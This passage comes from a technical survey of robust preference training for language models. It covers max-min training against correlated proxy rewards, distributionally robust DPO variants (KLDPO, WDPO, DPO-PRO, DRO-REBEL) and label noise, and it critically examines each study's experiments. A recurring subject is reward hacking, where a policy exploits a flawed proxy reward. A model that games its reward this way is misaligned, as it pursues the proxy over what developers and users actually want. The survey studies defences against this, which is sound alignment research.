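$$\mathbb E_\pi[R]=\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[w\,R].$$

Now let $m=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]$ and write $w-1=m\,\hat r+e$. The first part follows the proxy. The remainder $e$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a mean square of $\chi^2-m^2$. Every reward in the set has the form $R=c\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,v$, where $v$ has mean zero and standard deviation one and is uncorrelated with the proxy, so

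$$\mathbb E_\pi[R]=c\,m+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[e\,v].$$

The adversary controls only $v$, and it does most damage by pointing $v$ directly against $e$. This gives its reward in closed form,

$$R_{\text{worst}}=c\,\hat r-\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\frac{w-1-m\,\hat r}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}},$$

and the guaranteed gain over the reference policy,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

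Liu and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers. Training then needs no separate search for the worst reward. PPO can maximise the right-hand side of the bound once a second network has estimated $w$.

The table applies both bounds to policies with a proxy gain of $m=1$.

| $c$ | $\chi^2$ | Max-min bound | ORPO bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | 2 | −0.52 | −0.74 |
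| 0.9 | 2 | +0.46 | +0.43 |

The max-min bound is higher because it is the exact worst case. But when $m$ is positive, both bounds are above zero exactly when $m^2>(1-c^2)\chi^2$, so any policy certified by max-min training is also certified by the ORPO bound. Max-min training still ranks policies differently because its bound is exact. The condition is hard to meet with a weak proxy. At $c=0.4$, the proxy gain must exceed about 92 per cent of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, compared with 44 per cent at $c=0.9$.

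To see what kind of policy passes, suppose the reference policy gives four responses equally often, their proxy scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and $c=0.4$.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled proxy reward | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | |
| Policy that always gives the first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.47 |
| Worst reward for that policy | −0.47 | 1.52 | 0.16 | −1.21 | |
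| Max-min policy | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% | +0.30 |

If a policy always gives the top-scoring response, the adversary chooses a reward function that makes that response mediocre and the runner-up excellent. This reward still has a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy, mostly because both give the last response a low score. The max-min policy changes each response's probability in proportion to its proxy score. This makes $e$ zero, so the policy gains 0.30 whichever reward function in the set the adversary chooses.

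The adversary can make rare responses far worse here than it can under a KL penalty. The limit on the standard deviation allows a response with reference probability $\pi_0$ to be roughly $1/\sqrt{\pi_0}$ standard deviations below average. That is about 1,000 standard deviations for a one-in-a-million response, and there is no limit for a response that the reference policy never gives. The guarantee therefore holds only for policies whose responses all have nonzero probability under the reference policy.

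For language models, a high correlation alone can also make the proxy look much better than it is. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance in both rewards comes from the prompts, because some questions are easy to answer well. The two rewards could then correlate at 0.8 even if they were unrelated in how they rank the responses to any one prompt. The bound correctly gives no positive guarantee in this case. The policy cannot change the prompts, so its proxy gain is at most 45 per cent of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and a positive guarantee at $c=0.8$ requires 60 per cent.

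### Experiments in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings where the proxy is known to be flawed. In traffic control, the proxy uses speed in place of commuting time. In pandemic policy, the proxy leaves out political cost. In glucose monitoring, it counts the patient's expected costs, while the true reward depends on blood glucose. In a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes, the proxy adds a bonus for standing at the sprinkler. In RLHF, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.

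Liu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and chose $c$ for each environment by searching over several values. Their main baseline was ORPO. Both ORPO and their method estimate $w$ with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The original ORPO gave its discriminator only a few updates per round, and Liu and colleagues trained theirs for longer. They therefore added a version of ORPO with the same extra training, to separate the effect of the new objective from that of better estimates.

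All returns in the table are in rescaled units, in which the reference policy scores zero.

| Environment and method | True | Proxy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: ORPO | 16.9 | 3.4 | −19,600 |
| Traffic: ORPO, extra training | 10.3 | 1.4 | −13,500 |
| Traffic: max-min | 12.7 | 3.6 | −268 |
| Traffic: linear max-min | 16.5 | 2.4 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic: ORPO | −1.0 | 1.8 | −5,310,000 |
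| Pandemic: ORPO, extra training | 1.2 | 1.2 | −4,460,000 |
| Pandemic: max-min | 1.3 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Pandemic: linear max-min | 3.7 | 7.6 | −682,000 |
| Glucose: ORPO | 6,000 | 100 | −27.5 |
| Glucose: ORPO, extra training | 6,300 | 116 | −8.8 |
| Glucose: max-min | 6,300 | 103 | −1.7 |
| Tomato: ORPO | 6.3 | 6.8 | −1.5 |
| Tomato: ORPO, extra training | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Tomato: max-min | 4.6 | 4.7 | −1.4 |
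| RLHF: ORPO | 8.3 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| RLHF: max-min | 5.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training achieves the best worst-case return in every environment except the tomato one, where ORPO with extra training does better. This is weak evidence of safety, because max-min training maximises worst-case return.

Every figure in the worst-case column is negative, so the unchanged reference policy, which scores zero, would have beaten all the trained policies on this measure. The reference policy is one of the options in the max-min problem, so an exact solution could never score below zero. Either training stopped well short of the best policy, or the estimates of $w$ were poor. The theorem did not guarantee an improvement in any of the five environments.

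The true returns are better evidence of whether the methods prevent reward hacking. Only ORPO in the pandemic environment had a lower true return than the reference policy. Max-min training avoided this, as did ORPO with extra training. ORPO had a higher true return than max-min training in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF. That comparison somewhat favours ORPO because its settings were chosen for the best true return, which developers could not measure in practice.

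Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble of reward models in RLHF. The ensemble reached a higher proxy score than max-min training or ORPO, but it raised the true score the least, from 15.97 to 16.12 on the original scale, compared with 16.32 for max-min training and 16.51 for ORPO.

The worst-case averages also exclude trajectories in which a policy visited states and actions that the reference policy had not covered. Liu and colleagues reported separately how often such visits occurred, but a correlated proxy can be arbitrarily wrong there. In traffic control, ORPO spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in these uncovered areas and both max-min versions spent none, an advantage for the max-min versions that the averages in the table do not reflect.

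In the tomato environment, the figures were 0.003 per cent for ORPO with extra training and 0.001 per cent for max-min training. That difference would reverse their order in the table only if the reward on the unfamiliar squares were about 13,500 standard deviations below average. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator detected no uncovered behaviour under any policy, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to recognise it.

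Some of their other tests don't have the first weakness. In the traffic and pandemic environments, they scored the finished policies on 1,000 randomly sampled reward functions at each of several correlation levels. Max-min training had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of levels. It also had the highest average in the tomato environment, where they scored policies on 20 noisy versions of the proxy. But those versions used the original proxy reward wherever the reference policy had not been, so they treated the proxy as correct exactly where nothing supports it.

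### Rewards built from known features

The set of all correlated reward functions includes many that no designer would write, so Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller set. In this set, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with unknown, non-negative weights. The adversary now chooses the weights, and its best choice again has a closed form after a transformation that makes the features uncorrelated.

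They measured the worst case over such rewards twice, first using the proxy's features and then using the true reward's features, some of which the policy had not encountered in training.

| Worst case over weighted features | ORPO | ORPO, extra training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.44 | −0.06 | +0.20 |
| Traffic, true reward's features | −0.83 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
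| Pandemic, proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.36 | −1.11 | +0.65 |
| Pandemic, true reward's features | −2.65 | −1.36 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

Linear max-min training is the only method that beats the reference policy in the worst case when it has the right features. If features are missing, it loses that advantage in both environments, and in traffic control it does worse than general max-min training, whose result does not change. The smaller set of possible rewards is therefore better if the designers know everything that matters, but they usually turn to robust training because they are unsure of that.

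The adversary's weights can also reveal gaps in the proxy. For the linear policy in the pandemic environment, about three-quarters of the total weight went to political cost, the feature the proxy omits. The weights are sometimes harder to interpret. In traffic control, the adversary put most of its weight on acceleration during training and almost none on the gap between cars, but in the final evaluation it did the reverse.

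### Rewards that explain the preference data

The correlation $c$ is hard to know without access to the true reward. Preference data offer a more direct test: how well does a reward function predict the labels? Let $\mathcal L(r)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss of reward $r$ on the data, and charge the adversary $\eta$ for each unit of loss. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_b[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\eta\,\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

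where $b$ is a baseline policy, for example the distribution of winning responses. Subtracting the baseline's reward stops the adversary from lowering every score at once, which would cost it nothing.

If the set of rewards is convex and bounded, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter. For a fixed reward the best policy is the exponential one from the derivation of DPO, and substituting it reduces the whole problem to minimising

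$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\frac{\beta}{\eta}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim b}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Zhihan Liu and co-authors pointed out this connection in 2024 and described the supervised loss as an adversarial regularizer. So developers who add some imitation of good answers to DPO are already training against a worst-case reward.

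At the solution, the derivative with respect to each response's reward must be zero, which for a single prompt gives

$$\pi(y)=b(y)-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial r(y)}.$$

The policy departs from the baseline only as far as the comparisons move it, and a response that appears in no comparison keeps its baseline probability. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, the reference and baseline policies both give each a probability of one third, and in the only comparison, A beats B. DPO alone can drive its loss to zero by driving B's probability to zero, and nothing in the loss stops most of the probability B loses from going to C, which was never compared. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the combined loss gives A 41 per cent, B 26 per cent and C still 33 per cent.

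Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, take a simpler route from the same kind of data. They allow the reward of each response to lie anywhere within a margin $\kappa(x,y)$ of its estimate. The worst case then subtracts the full margin from every response, and the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y))/\beta}.$$

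This is the DPO policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ and rescaled, so developers can apply it to a finished DPO model without retraining.

The margins are calculated from a graph in which each response is a point, and the strength of the link between two responses is the number of times labellers have compared them. Strong links and short chains of links lead to small margins. If labellers have compared A with B 100 times and B with C four times, the margin for C is nearly twice that for A. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if chains of comparisons connect all the responses, then with high probability all the true rewards lie within their margins.

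The size of the margins may be a serious problem. In the theorem, they grow with the inverse of the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the allowed range of rewards, and that slope shrinks exponentially as the range widens. If rewards can range from −5 to 5 instead of from −1 to 1, the margins become more than 2,000 times larger. Preference datasets also often have only two responses per prompt, which leaves every other response unconnected.

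In a grid world with uneven data and twice the usual randomness in the environment, the robust policy earned 0.609 compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73 per cent less often. The language model test, on a model with half a billion parameters, shows very little. Ahmed and colleagues replaced the graph-based margin with a score for how ambiguous each prompt was. Accuracy stayed at 58 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 48 to 67 per cent, which includes chance. If the score is the same for every response to a prompt, rescaling the probabilities cancels it out and the policy does not change.

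Like χPO, neither method protects against labellers who are consistently mistaken. The true reward then fits the data poorly, so the adversary either incurs a large penalty for choosing it or cannot choose it.

### Differences that do not affect behaviour

An ambiguity set can be large without containing many different goals. Adding a constant to every response's reward changes no decision, and tasks with several steps allow other such changes. For example, we can assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every policy keeps its rank because these terms cancel over a whole run, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

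Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that ordinary ambiguity sets contain whole lines of such equivalent rewards. This is harmless in theory, but an adversary that learns from a limited number of runs has noisy estimates of which way to move, so it can drift along these lines without finding a worse reward. The policy then trains against an adversary that is too weak. Liu, Summa and colleagues replace each family of equivalent rewards with a single representative, and report higher returns, faster training and smaller losses under altered rewards than with standard robust methods. This helps less with the closed-form adversary for correlated proxies, because that adversary does not search.

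They also prove that the replacement leaves every policy's worst case unchanged, but only under the convention that the added terms contribute nothing to the total return. The convention matters in their two-action example, where each action's reward can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and only that one step counts. In the original set, every policy has a worst case of 0. If the representative of each family sets the second action's reward to zero, the worst case is minus the probability of the first action, so the best policy always takes the second. If the representative instead makes the two rewards add up to zero, the best policy takes each action half the time. The two cases have the same families of equivalent rewards and differ only in the zero point, as in Lavaland and the minimum over an ensemble. Liu, Summa and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that enforces the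 convention.

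## Does robust preference training survive shifts in prompts and labels?

Methods that search for the worst reward still use the preference data to determine which rewards are plausible. The data may be unreliable if some labels are wrong or if they come from people unlike the users, as in the earlier chatbot example, where the data come from adults with colds and the users are parents of newborns. To guard against this, developers can put the ambiguity set around the data.

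Let $z$ stand for one comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, and let $\hat P$ be the distribution of comparisons in the training set. Robust DPO solves

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U(\hat P)}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(h)\big],\qquad \ell(h)=\log\big(1+e^{-h}\big),$$

where $h$ is the margin, the amount by which the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ of the recorded winner exceeds that of the loser. Here $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss, and the adversary raises it instead of lowering a reward.

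*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) splits the distribution of comparisons into three factors: how often each prompt occurs, which responses the model writes, and how likely a labeller is to prefer the first response. Methods differ mainly in which of these they let the adversary change. Suppose 70 per cent of labellers prefer answer A over answer B for a question about fever. An adversary that can reweight whole comparisons may make fever questions more common, or give more weight to the 30 per cent of labels that favour B. An adversary limited to prompts can do only the first, and one limited to labels can do only the second.

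### Shifting whole comparisons

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let the adversary change all three factors. They propose KLDPO, which uses a KL set, and WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein set.

KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell/\eta}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison and $\eta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the training data. For the DPO loss, $e^{\ell}$ equals $1/\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma(h)$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the recorded label. At $\eta=1$, a comparison whose label has a probability of 10 per cent therefore gets nine times the weight of one whose label has a probability of 90 per cent. Xu and colleagues used much smaller values of $\eta$, down to 0.005. At 0.005, the formula gives a comparison at 50 per cent about 50 times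 the weight of one at 51 per cent, so a few comparisons with the highest losses can dominate the update.

WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss equal to the radius times the root-mean-square size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. This discourages policies whose loss would jump if a comparison changed slightly. Text comes in discrete words, so calculating the gradient requires a numerical representation of the text. The penalty matches the true Wasserstein worst case only if the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. A radius of that size is right for errors due to a small sample, but collecting more data from adults with colds doesn't shrink the gap between them and parents of newborns.

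Xu and colleagues prove that with a simple class of policies and data that cover every relevant direction, the learned parameters approach the ideal robust ones at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, argue that the proof has a gap because it bounds the sampling error for a policy fixed in advance, then applies that bound to a policy trained on the same data. They supply the missing step for their own method.

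In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences weighted 10 per cent towards anger and 90 per cent towards fear, then raised the weight on anger at test time. DPO scored best near the training mixture and much worse far from it, while both robust methods stayed stable. Sahu and Wells repeated the test and called the improvement over DPO modest. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of objectives from the ArmoRM reward model. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test objectives, three of which were not used in training.

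In the third experiment, the model wrote ten responses to each prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores formed a comparison. The table gives the trained models' scores on six standard benchmarks, with KLDPO's robustness parameter set to 0.005.

| Benchmark | 3B: DPO | 3B: WDPO | 3B: KLDPO | 8B: DPO | 8B: KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
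| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| MATH | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains in mathematics and instruction following are large, but its MUSR score fell by ten points at 8 billion parameters. (Xu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run WDPO at that size.) The comparison omits the models' scores before preference training. An instruction-tuned model that scores 0.03 in mathematics after DPO may have lost ability during training, in which case KLDPO would only have done less damage. These benchmarks also measure skill, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model suits people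 with different preferences.

### Total variation and the hardest pair in the batch

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) aim to protect against new kinds of prompts. They use total variation sets to make reward model training, policy training on that reward model, and DPO robust. The adversary changes only the prompts in policy training, but it can reweight whole comparisons in reward modelling and DPO.

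At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of comparisons, finds the worst weights within the radius $\varepsilon$, and uses them to update the model. For example, with ten comparisons and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the algorithm takes all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest loss and adds it to the one with the highest, whose weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. At $\varepsilon=0.9$, the comparison with the highest loss has all the weight.

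For linear reward models and a simple class of policies, Mandal and colleagues prove that reward modelling and DPO come within $\delta$ of the best robust loss after about $1/\delta^2$ steps with batches of about $1/\delta^2$ comparisons. The batches must be large because the worst case in a small batch differs from the worst case in the full data. Their theorem for policy training covers the natural policy gradient algorithm, but they used PPO with reweighted rewards in their experiments.

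The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Gemma models with 2 billion parameters ranked correctly after training on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The two reward-model columns show results on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The DPO columns cover held-out Unified-Feedback data and two unfamiliar datasets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Radius | Reward model: average | Reward model: reasoning | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH | DPO: MT-Bench |
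|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3 | 66.8 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 47.4 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

A small radius slightly improved the reward model on average. The gain was larger in reasoning, which Mandal and colleagues say they cannot yet explain. A large radius made the model much less accurate in some runs. At a radius of 1.0, reasoning accuracy averaged 44.7 per cent over five runs, but it was above 70 per cent on every type of problem in the one run they broke down by type.

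With DPO, by contrast, accuracy on familiar data rose steadily with the radius, although training for the worst case should normally reduce it. Perhaps standard DPO had not finished learning, and putting extra weight on the hardest comparisons sped up that learning. If so, part of the gain on unfamiliar data may also come from faster learning.

Robust PPO's accuracy on HHH Alignment and MT-Bench stayed within about a point of standard PPO's at most radii. Its best results came at a radius of 0.1, where it scored 68.1 per cent against 66.9 on HHH Alignment and 61.6 against 59.9 on MT-Bench. Training a policy on the worst prompts also has a flaw that robust DPO avoids. The adversary gives more weight to prompts with low rewards, but preference comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. If the reward model scores every answer to tax questions five points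 lower than every answer to cooking questions, the adversary will concentrate on tax, even if the policy answers those questions perfectly.

### An objection from classification

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this kind of reweighting may achieve nothing in classification. A classifier is either right or wrong about each example, so the adversary can only do damage by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. The resulting worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a chi-squared set of radius 0.1, an ordinary error rate of 10 per cent gives a worst-case error of 19.5 per cent, and a rate of 20 per cent gives about 33 per cent. The classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution therefore also has the best worst case, as long as that worst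 case is below 100 per cent.

In practice, developers train classifiers with smoother losses, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that if the classifier can take any form and the training distribution is known exactly, robust training with such a loss can still return the classifier that is best for that distribution. When data and models are limited, robust training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They attribute this to the mismatch between the smooth loss and classification error, and to the freedom of the adversary, which can change the labels for any input. They propose restricting the adversary to shifts with a known structure, as group-weighted methods do.

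The theorem carries over to which response a policy ranks higher, because DPO is logistic classification of comparisons. But the policy also determines how often the language model gives each response, so the size of the margin matters as well as its sign.

The KL set shows what happens to the margin. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, data are unlimited and the policy can fit every pair separately. Take a pair whose first response wins with probability $q$, and let $s=\sigma(h)$ be the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to that outcome. The KL adversary with price $\eta$ turns the average loss into $\eta\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell/\eta}]$, so the best policy minimises, for each pair,

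$$q\,s^{-1/\eta}+(1-q)(1-s)^{-1/\eta}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Ordinary DPO would give $s=q$. The robust policy keeps every ranking but shrinks every margin by the same factor, as DPO would with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta(1+\eta)/\eta$. In this ideal case, KL-robust DPO is therefore ordinary DPO with a stronger KL penalty. Setting $\eta=1$ doubles $\beta$, and setting $\eta=0.05$, as Xu and colleagues did for their smallest model, multiplies it by 21.

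Real policies cannot fit every pair separately. A small model may have to do worse on questions about newborns to do better on questions about colds, and reweighting can change that trade-off, so robust training may still help. The ideal case still suggests comparing robust training with DPO at several values of $\beta$, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy also changes less when preferences shift. Xu and colleagues' main results lack this comparison. For their smallest model, they did compare KLDPO with DPO stopped at three different points, which also limits training, and KLDPO still followed instructions better (0.56 against 0.48).

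### High loss can mean a rare case or a wrong label

A comparison may have a high loss because it represents users the policy serves badly, or because the labeller clicked on the wrong answer. Since the loss alone does not distinguish these cases, an adversary that reweights comparisons by loss raises the weight of both.

Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong at random and everyone would otherwise agree, so $q=0.9$. By the formula above, the robust policy settles at $s=0.75$ when $\eta=1$. The adversary has raised the wrong labels' share of the weight from 10 to 25 per cent, so the policy learns as if a quarter of the labels were wrong.

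Dr. DPO (2024), an earlier application of DRO to DPO, was meant for noisy labels. Kim and colleagues give its loss as $\eta\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell/\eta}]$, which has the amplifying effect just described. Reversing both signs gives $-\eta\log\mathbb E[e^{-\ell/\eta}]$, which lowers the weight of comparisons with a high loss. That suits a dataset in which most high-loss comparisons are mistakes, but it optimizes for the best case in the KL set instead of the worst, and it gives little weight to rare users whose labels are correct.

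Kim and colleagues avoid the choice by not reweighting the comparisons. They argue that developers control the prompts and responses and can collect more of them, whereas noise in human judgement persists however many labels they collect. This argument is convincing for random noise, but developers who collect more questions about colds still won't learn what parents of newborns ask.

In their method, DPO-PRO, the adversary changes only the label probability for each pair, within a chi-squared set. Its best choice is

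$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\varepsilon\,q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with the sign that contradicts the policy's current ranking. Let $h$ now be the margin of the first response over the second. Since $\ell(h)-\ell(-h)=-h$, the robust loss is the ordinary one plus a penalty proportional to the margin:

$$q\,\ell(h)+(1-q)\,\ell(-h)+\sqrt{\varepsilon\,q(1-q)}\;|h|,$$

as long as $\hat p$ has not reached 0 or 1. The penalty is largest for pairs on which people are evenly split. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a policy that can fit each pair separately lowers a 95 per cent preference to about 88 per cent and a 70 per cent preference to about 56 per cent. If the preference is anywhere between 35 and 65 per cent, the best margin is zero, so the loss treats a pair on which 64 per cent of people agree as if it held no information.

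DPO-PRO is exact and adds almost no computation, but it needs an estimate of $q$, for example from several labellers, repeated queries to a language model or a reward model's scores. With one yes-or-no label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes and the method is plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing these 0s and 1s with slightly less extreme values.

They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, with Phi-3-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They added noise by mixing each correct preference probability with its reverse, so 30 per cent noise turns a 90 per cent preference into a 66 per cent one. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset.

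| Win rate (%) | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scored by a reward model** | | | |
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\varepsilon=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |
| **Judged by GPT-4o mini** | | | |
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\varepsilon=0.008$ | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
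| DPO-PRO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO gets the highest reward-model scores at every noise level, but in their results both DPO and Dr. DPO score higher at 30 per cent noise. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Dr. DPO did better at both lower noise levels. The table has no margins of error, and many of the gaps are only one or two points.

A second test used real data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that phones expectant and new mothers in India with health advice. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to turn instructions such as "prioritise young mothers" into reward functions for allocating calls from health workers. Without label noise, DPO won 55 per cent of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35 per cent. With 30 per cent noise, DPO fell to 45 per cent, while DPO-PRO rose to 64 per cent and Dr. DPO rose from 40 to 55 per cent. Two methods did better with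 noisier labels, which suggests that the measurement is unstable, so this test is weak evidence for any of the methods.

Other methods assume that a pair's single recorded label may be wrong. Suppose the adversary can flip it with a probability of at most $\delta$. The adversary does so only when the policy ranks the pair as the label does, because only then does flipping increase the loss, which becomes $\ell(h)+\delta h$. Training therefore stops increasing the margin $h$ once the implicit reward gives the label a probability of $1-\delta$, whereas plain DPO would keep raising that probability towards 1. *TPO* (2026) derives a one-sided penalty of this kind from a Wasserstein set, and also lets the adversary change the prompts and the weights of different groups.

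*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to rankings of several responses. It keeps the prompt and the list of responses fixed and perturbs only the ranking. Its loss combines the ordinary loss for the recorded ranking with the loss for the worst possible ranking. The method helped most when ranking noise often put the wrong response first.

### Learning from the size of a preference

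DPO uses only which response won, so it treats a narrow win and a clear one alike. Sahu and Wells start from REBEL, an algorithm that learns from the difference in reward. In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores both. REBEL then adjusts the policy to reduce

$$\left(\frac1s\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

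where $s$ is a step size. The policy's relative preference for the first response thus changes in proportion to that response's lead in reward.

DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case average of this loss over a set of data distributions, defined by Wasserstein distance, KL divergence or chi-squared divergence. The Wasserstein and KL versions use the same approximations as WDPO and KLDPO, respectively. The chi-squared version finds the worst-case weights on the training examples by searching over a single number.

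Sahu and Wells prove that, with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the policy's parameters falls roughly as $d/n$ for the Wasserstein and KL sets, the same rate as without robustness. Earlier analyses of robust DPO gave only the slower rate $\sqrt{d/n}$. The proof requires the responses to stay varied enough in every round of training, even after the adversary reweights them. Sahu and Wells also claim the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO in their introduction, but they call the extension to DPO a conjecture in their conclusion.

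They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM scores, then tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate set of human preferences. A model succeeded on a pair if training had increased its relative preference for the response people chose. The 8-billion-parameter models succeeded on the following shares of pairs.

| Method | Not robust | Wasserstein | KL | Chi-squared |
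|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.9% | 74.2% | 75.4% | – |
| REBEL | 75.0% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The switch from DPO to REBEL gained 2.1 points, and the chi-squared set added 3.0 more. The reported margins of error are a little over one point, so the order of the three robust REBEL versions is uncertain. Chi-squared did best here and in the emotion test, although it is the only set for which Sahu and Wells prove just the slower rate. This test measures how well a model ranks responses that someone else wrote, which may not reflect the quality of its own responses.

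Hu and colleagues' result about classifiers does not apply to REBEL, which is a regression method. They warn that robust training can work for regression but may become extremely sensitive to outliers. Squared error makes this worse. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the adversary gives a DPO comparison with a margin of −3 about 21 times the weight of one with no loss. For a REBEL comparison whose reward difference is off by 3, the ratio is about 8,100, so one badly scored response could dominate a batch.

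### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

All of these methods assume that the preferences they start from are roughly right. Sahu and Wells explicitly assume that the measured difference in reward is the true difference plus noise that averages zero. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers violates this assumption.

If labellers always choose the more confident answer, even when it is false, adversarial reweighting cannot correct the bias, because the more confident answer wins every comparison. DPO-PRO also applies almost no penalty, because the labels are nearly unanimous. Dong lists systematically wrong labels among the limits of robust DPO, and adds that the distance used to define a Wasserstein set may not match people's judgments of similarity.

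The experiments rarely test for such errors. Xu and colleagues took both their training labels and their unseen objectives from ArmoRM, so a bias throughout that model would affect both. Kim and colleagues used a reward model to define the correct preferences, then corrupted them. Both studies therefore test robustness to noise or shifts in preferences that the experimenters already trusted.

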